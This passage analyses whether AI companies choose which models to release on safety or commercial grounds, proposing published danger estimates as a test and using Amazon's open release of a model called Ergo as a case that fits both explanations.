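Internal documents could help answer this question, especially records of models that a company considered publishing and then didn't. So far, courts have released only documents that one side in a lawsuit found useful. A company could also publish its danger estimate for every model, including those it keeps private, and the result that would have changed its decision. Outsiders could then check whether the models' estimated danger or their prices better predicted which ones the company published.

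Looking at more companies would help only if safety and commercial motives predicted different decisions for them. Amazon's release of Ergo as an open model on 1 December 2026 is consistent with both. Amazon earns revenue by renting out the computers on which people run such models, Ergo was about six months behind the frontier, and the United States had no open model to match the best Chinese ones, all of which predict the release. Amazon also had little safety reason to withhold Ergo, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public.
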